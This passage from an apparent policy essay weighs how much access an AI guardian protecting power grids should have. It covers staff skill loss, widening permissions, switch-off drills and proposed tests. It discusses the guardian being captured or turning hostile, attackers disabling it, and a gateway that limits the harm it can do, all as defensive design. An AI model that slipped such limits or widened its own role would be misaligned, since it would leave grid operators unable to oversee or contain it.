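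The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a 24 percent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 percent rise. The best estimate from Poland was a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Doctors in both countries could therefore have lost some skill, but less than the Polish estimate suggests. Neither result necessarily carries over to a control room. These doctors examined patients regularly, whereas a grid engineer may see a serious intrusion once in a career and have little skill to lose.

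Novices may never learn the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 programmers. Those who had AI help understood the material less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors, especially if they used the help passively.

Security analysts rely on AI when they have it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes over a year of fieldwork in a security operations centre, where analysts could use an AI companion for the last four months. In more than 90 percent of cases, they reused its output in the report that closed the ticket. The output may have been good, but analysts who almost always accept an AI's work get less practice at doing it themselves.

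A better guardian could leave an organisation less able to cope when the guardian fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulate an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its staff in practice. The more errors an automated checker catches, the less each hour of practice adds while the checker is working, so the organisation cuts back on practice. With the weakest checker, the organisation catches 86.8 percent of errors normally and 75 percent when the checker first fails. With the best one, it catches 99.3 percent normally but only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. Retraining closes most of the gap within ten periods, but that wouldn't help against an attack in the first period.

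These numbers come from a model in which errors are accidental. But Gan and Gan note that a failure after a long period of good service comes at "the moment a strategic attacker would choose".

In the 100-operator example, suppose staff lose so much skill over years of relying on a guardian that twice as many attacks would succeed without it. The bounded guardian would then leave 0.6 losses a year instead of 0.3. It would be worse than never having had a guardian only if the number of such attacks grew more than 3.3-fold (1 ÷ 0.3). The threshold is twofold for a monitoring-only guardian (1 ÷ 0.5) and ninefold for one with deep access (0.1 × 9 + 0.1 = 1). Skill loss is therefore a bigger problem for the restricted designs, which leave more of the work to people. However, if a guardian with deep access takes down all 100 grids, staff who are out of practice have to restart them.

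### Permissions that widen after each emergency

A guardian's access may start out limited and still grow, because managers will want to add a permission after each attack that gets through, and hardly anyone will argue for removing one. If the guardian starts with four permitted actions and gains one a year for ten years, the number of pairs engineers have to examine to check how the actions combine grows from six to 91.

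Utilities rarely publish such changes, so the clearest documented cases come from elsewhere. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which set several new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress repeatedly extended one of them, the power to demand business records, until it lapsed in 2020. A law is only loosely comparable to a gateway's permission list, but the case suggests that an expiry date forces people to reconsider a power without making them give it up. More recently, in software, Canonical loosened a check under pressure to move fast when it released AI-written patches before full review.

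Some designs widen the AI's role on purpose. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes handling more alerts automatically when the human operator is overloaded. To keep operators from learning to approve everything without looking, it would also require them to review a regular sample of the automated decisions. That safeguard seems sensible but is untested.

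The guardian could also drift from protecting the grid into running it. It already has the data, so somebody may ask it to schedule maintenance, then to forecast demand, then to balance the load. Each job is useful, but together they would make the grid depend on the guardian to function, which the operators set out to avoid.

A limit on total harm would help prevent this. The operators could agree that a hostile guardian must never be able to cripple more than five of them, and recalculate how many it could cripple before adding any permission. If a new permission would raise the number to eight, they would have to remove or tighten another. Emergency permissions should expire after, say, 30 days unless engineers can show on a copy of the network that those permissions would have stopped the attack. The operators should also put any job that keeps the power flowing on a separate system.

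### Drills with the guardian switched off

The most useful countermeasure is probably to switch the guardian off regularly. If a process stops, the operators learn that it had unintentionally come to depend on the guardian. They can also plant an attack while the guardian is off to test how much of their skill at detecting attacks staff have lost.

CISA already wants operators to rehearse something close to this. Through CI Fortify, it tells them to prepare for weeks or months without outside networks and to practise switching to manual operation. The July guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners includes creating and testing a plan to isolate vital systems. "If you haven’t tested it, you don’t really know if it’s going to work," CISA's Matthew Rogers said in September, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. He added that operators can start small,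 for instance by checking whether staff can communicate by backup methods, but only a test of the whole system gives a real answer.

In most drills, the guardian could keep running while its warnings go to a referee instead of the control room. The referee can step in if a real attack begins. Such a drill tests the staff but might not reveal any process that depends on the guardian, so the operators should sometimes turn the guardian off completely.

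Switching the guardian off completely for a short drill adds little risk. Suppose each operator turns off its bounded guardian for eight hours every quarter, or 32 hours a year. The guardians prevent the loss of 0.7 grids a year across the 100 operators, so having them off 0.37 percent of the time would mean losing about 0.003 more grids a year (0.7 × 0.0037). This assumes that attacks come at random times, but attackers who knew the schedule could wait for a drill. The operators should therefore keep the dates secret and never all switch off at once.

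Nuclear power has a useful precedent for keeping people in practice. As Gan and Gan explain, US reactor operators keep an active licence only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. By contrast, in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airline pilots to fly manually more often, but government auditors found three years later that it was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

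Staff also need some skill in reserve, because it fades while they wait for help. Gan and Gan calculate the amount as

*skill at the start = skill required ÷ q^(L − 1)*

where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. If staff keep 90 percent of their skill each month and retraining takes four months, they need 37 percent more than the minimum on the day the guardian fails (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37).

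When the best checker first fails, flagging more cases as suspicious can make up for some of the lost skill. In the simulation, accepting false alarms on 20 percent of normal cases instead of 5 percent raises detection at that point from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. A control room might do the equivalent by blocking every vendor session until the guardian is back.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

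People who disagree about access often disagree about four quantities, and tests could narrow the range for each.

Booz Allen's laboratory attack took 16 minutes, while Sandworm spent months preparing. These findings may be consistent, since an intruder can take months to get a foothold and minutes to use it. An independent laboratory should repeat the Booz Allen test on several plants with human defenders, start some of the attackers inside the network, and publish all the attack times, not just the fastest. If nine attacks in ten took longer than the 23 minutes the on-call engineer needed, monitoring might be enough for most operators. If most attacks were faster, some containment would have to be automatic.

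It is harder to determine whether one attack could bring down many operators. POWER reports that Iranian-linked groups have used data-wiping malware against several organisations at the same time, but wiping data is much easier than taking down a grid. Thapa and colleagues think AI could spread failures between systems but acknowledge that evidence is sparse. Only 23 of their sources dealt with this, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. Researchers could test for it by running the same AI attacker against copies of different operators' networks. If it defeats each network in 10 percent of attempts and the results are independent, it should defeat both networks in any given pair about 1 percent of the time. A result of 8 percent would mean that the networks share a weakness, which the researchers could then look for.

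No operating record will be long enough to show that a guardian with deep access stays below the 0.2 percent threshold. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become routine. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex, tightly connected systems small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee. Supporters of deep access can still reply, as Goertzel does, that the alternatives are risky too.

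Tests can at least show that a guardian is too unreliable. If testers captured it in one attempt out of 50, and real attackers made one comparable attempt a year, the chance of capture in a given year would be about 2 percent, ten times the threshold. A bounded guardian doesn't need such a low failure rate, because engineers can assume it is hostile and test whether the gateway still limits the harm.

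It remains unclear how much protection is lost when the guardian's access is restricted. Vermeer doubts that a tightly controlled AI could defeat a rogue one, while Thapa and colleagues favour bounded deployment. Neither view rests on a direct comparison of guardians with different levels of access. Researchers could make that comparison by testing the same AI model at each level on identical copies of a grid, with the same staff and attacks. About 60 attacks on each design would usually be enough to distinguish a guardian that stops 70 percent from one that stops 90 percent, but distinguishing 85 from 90 percent would take nearly 700. Some of the attackers should try to disable the guardian first, because deep access may add very little protection in that case.
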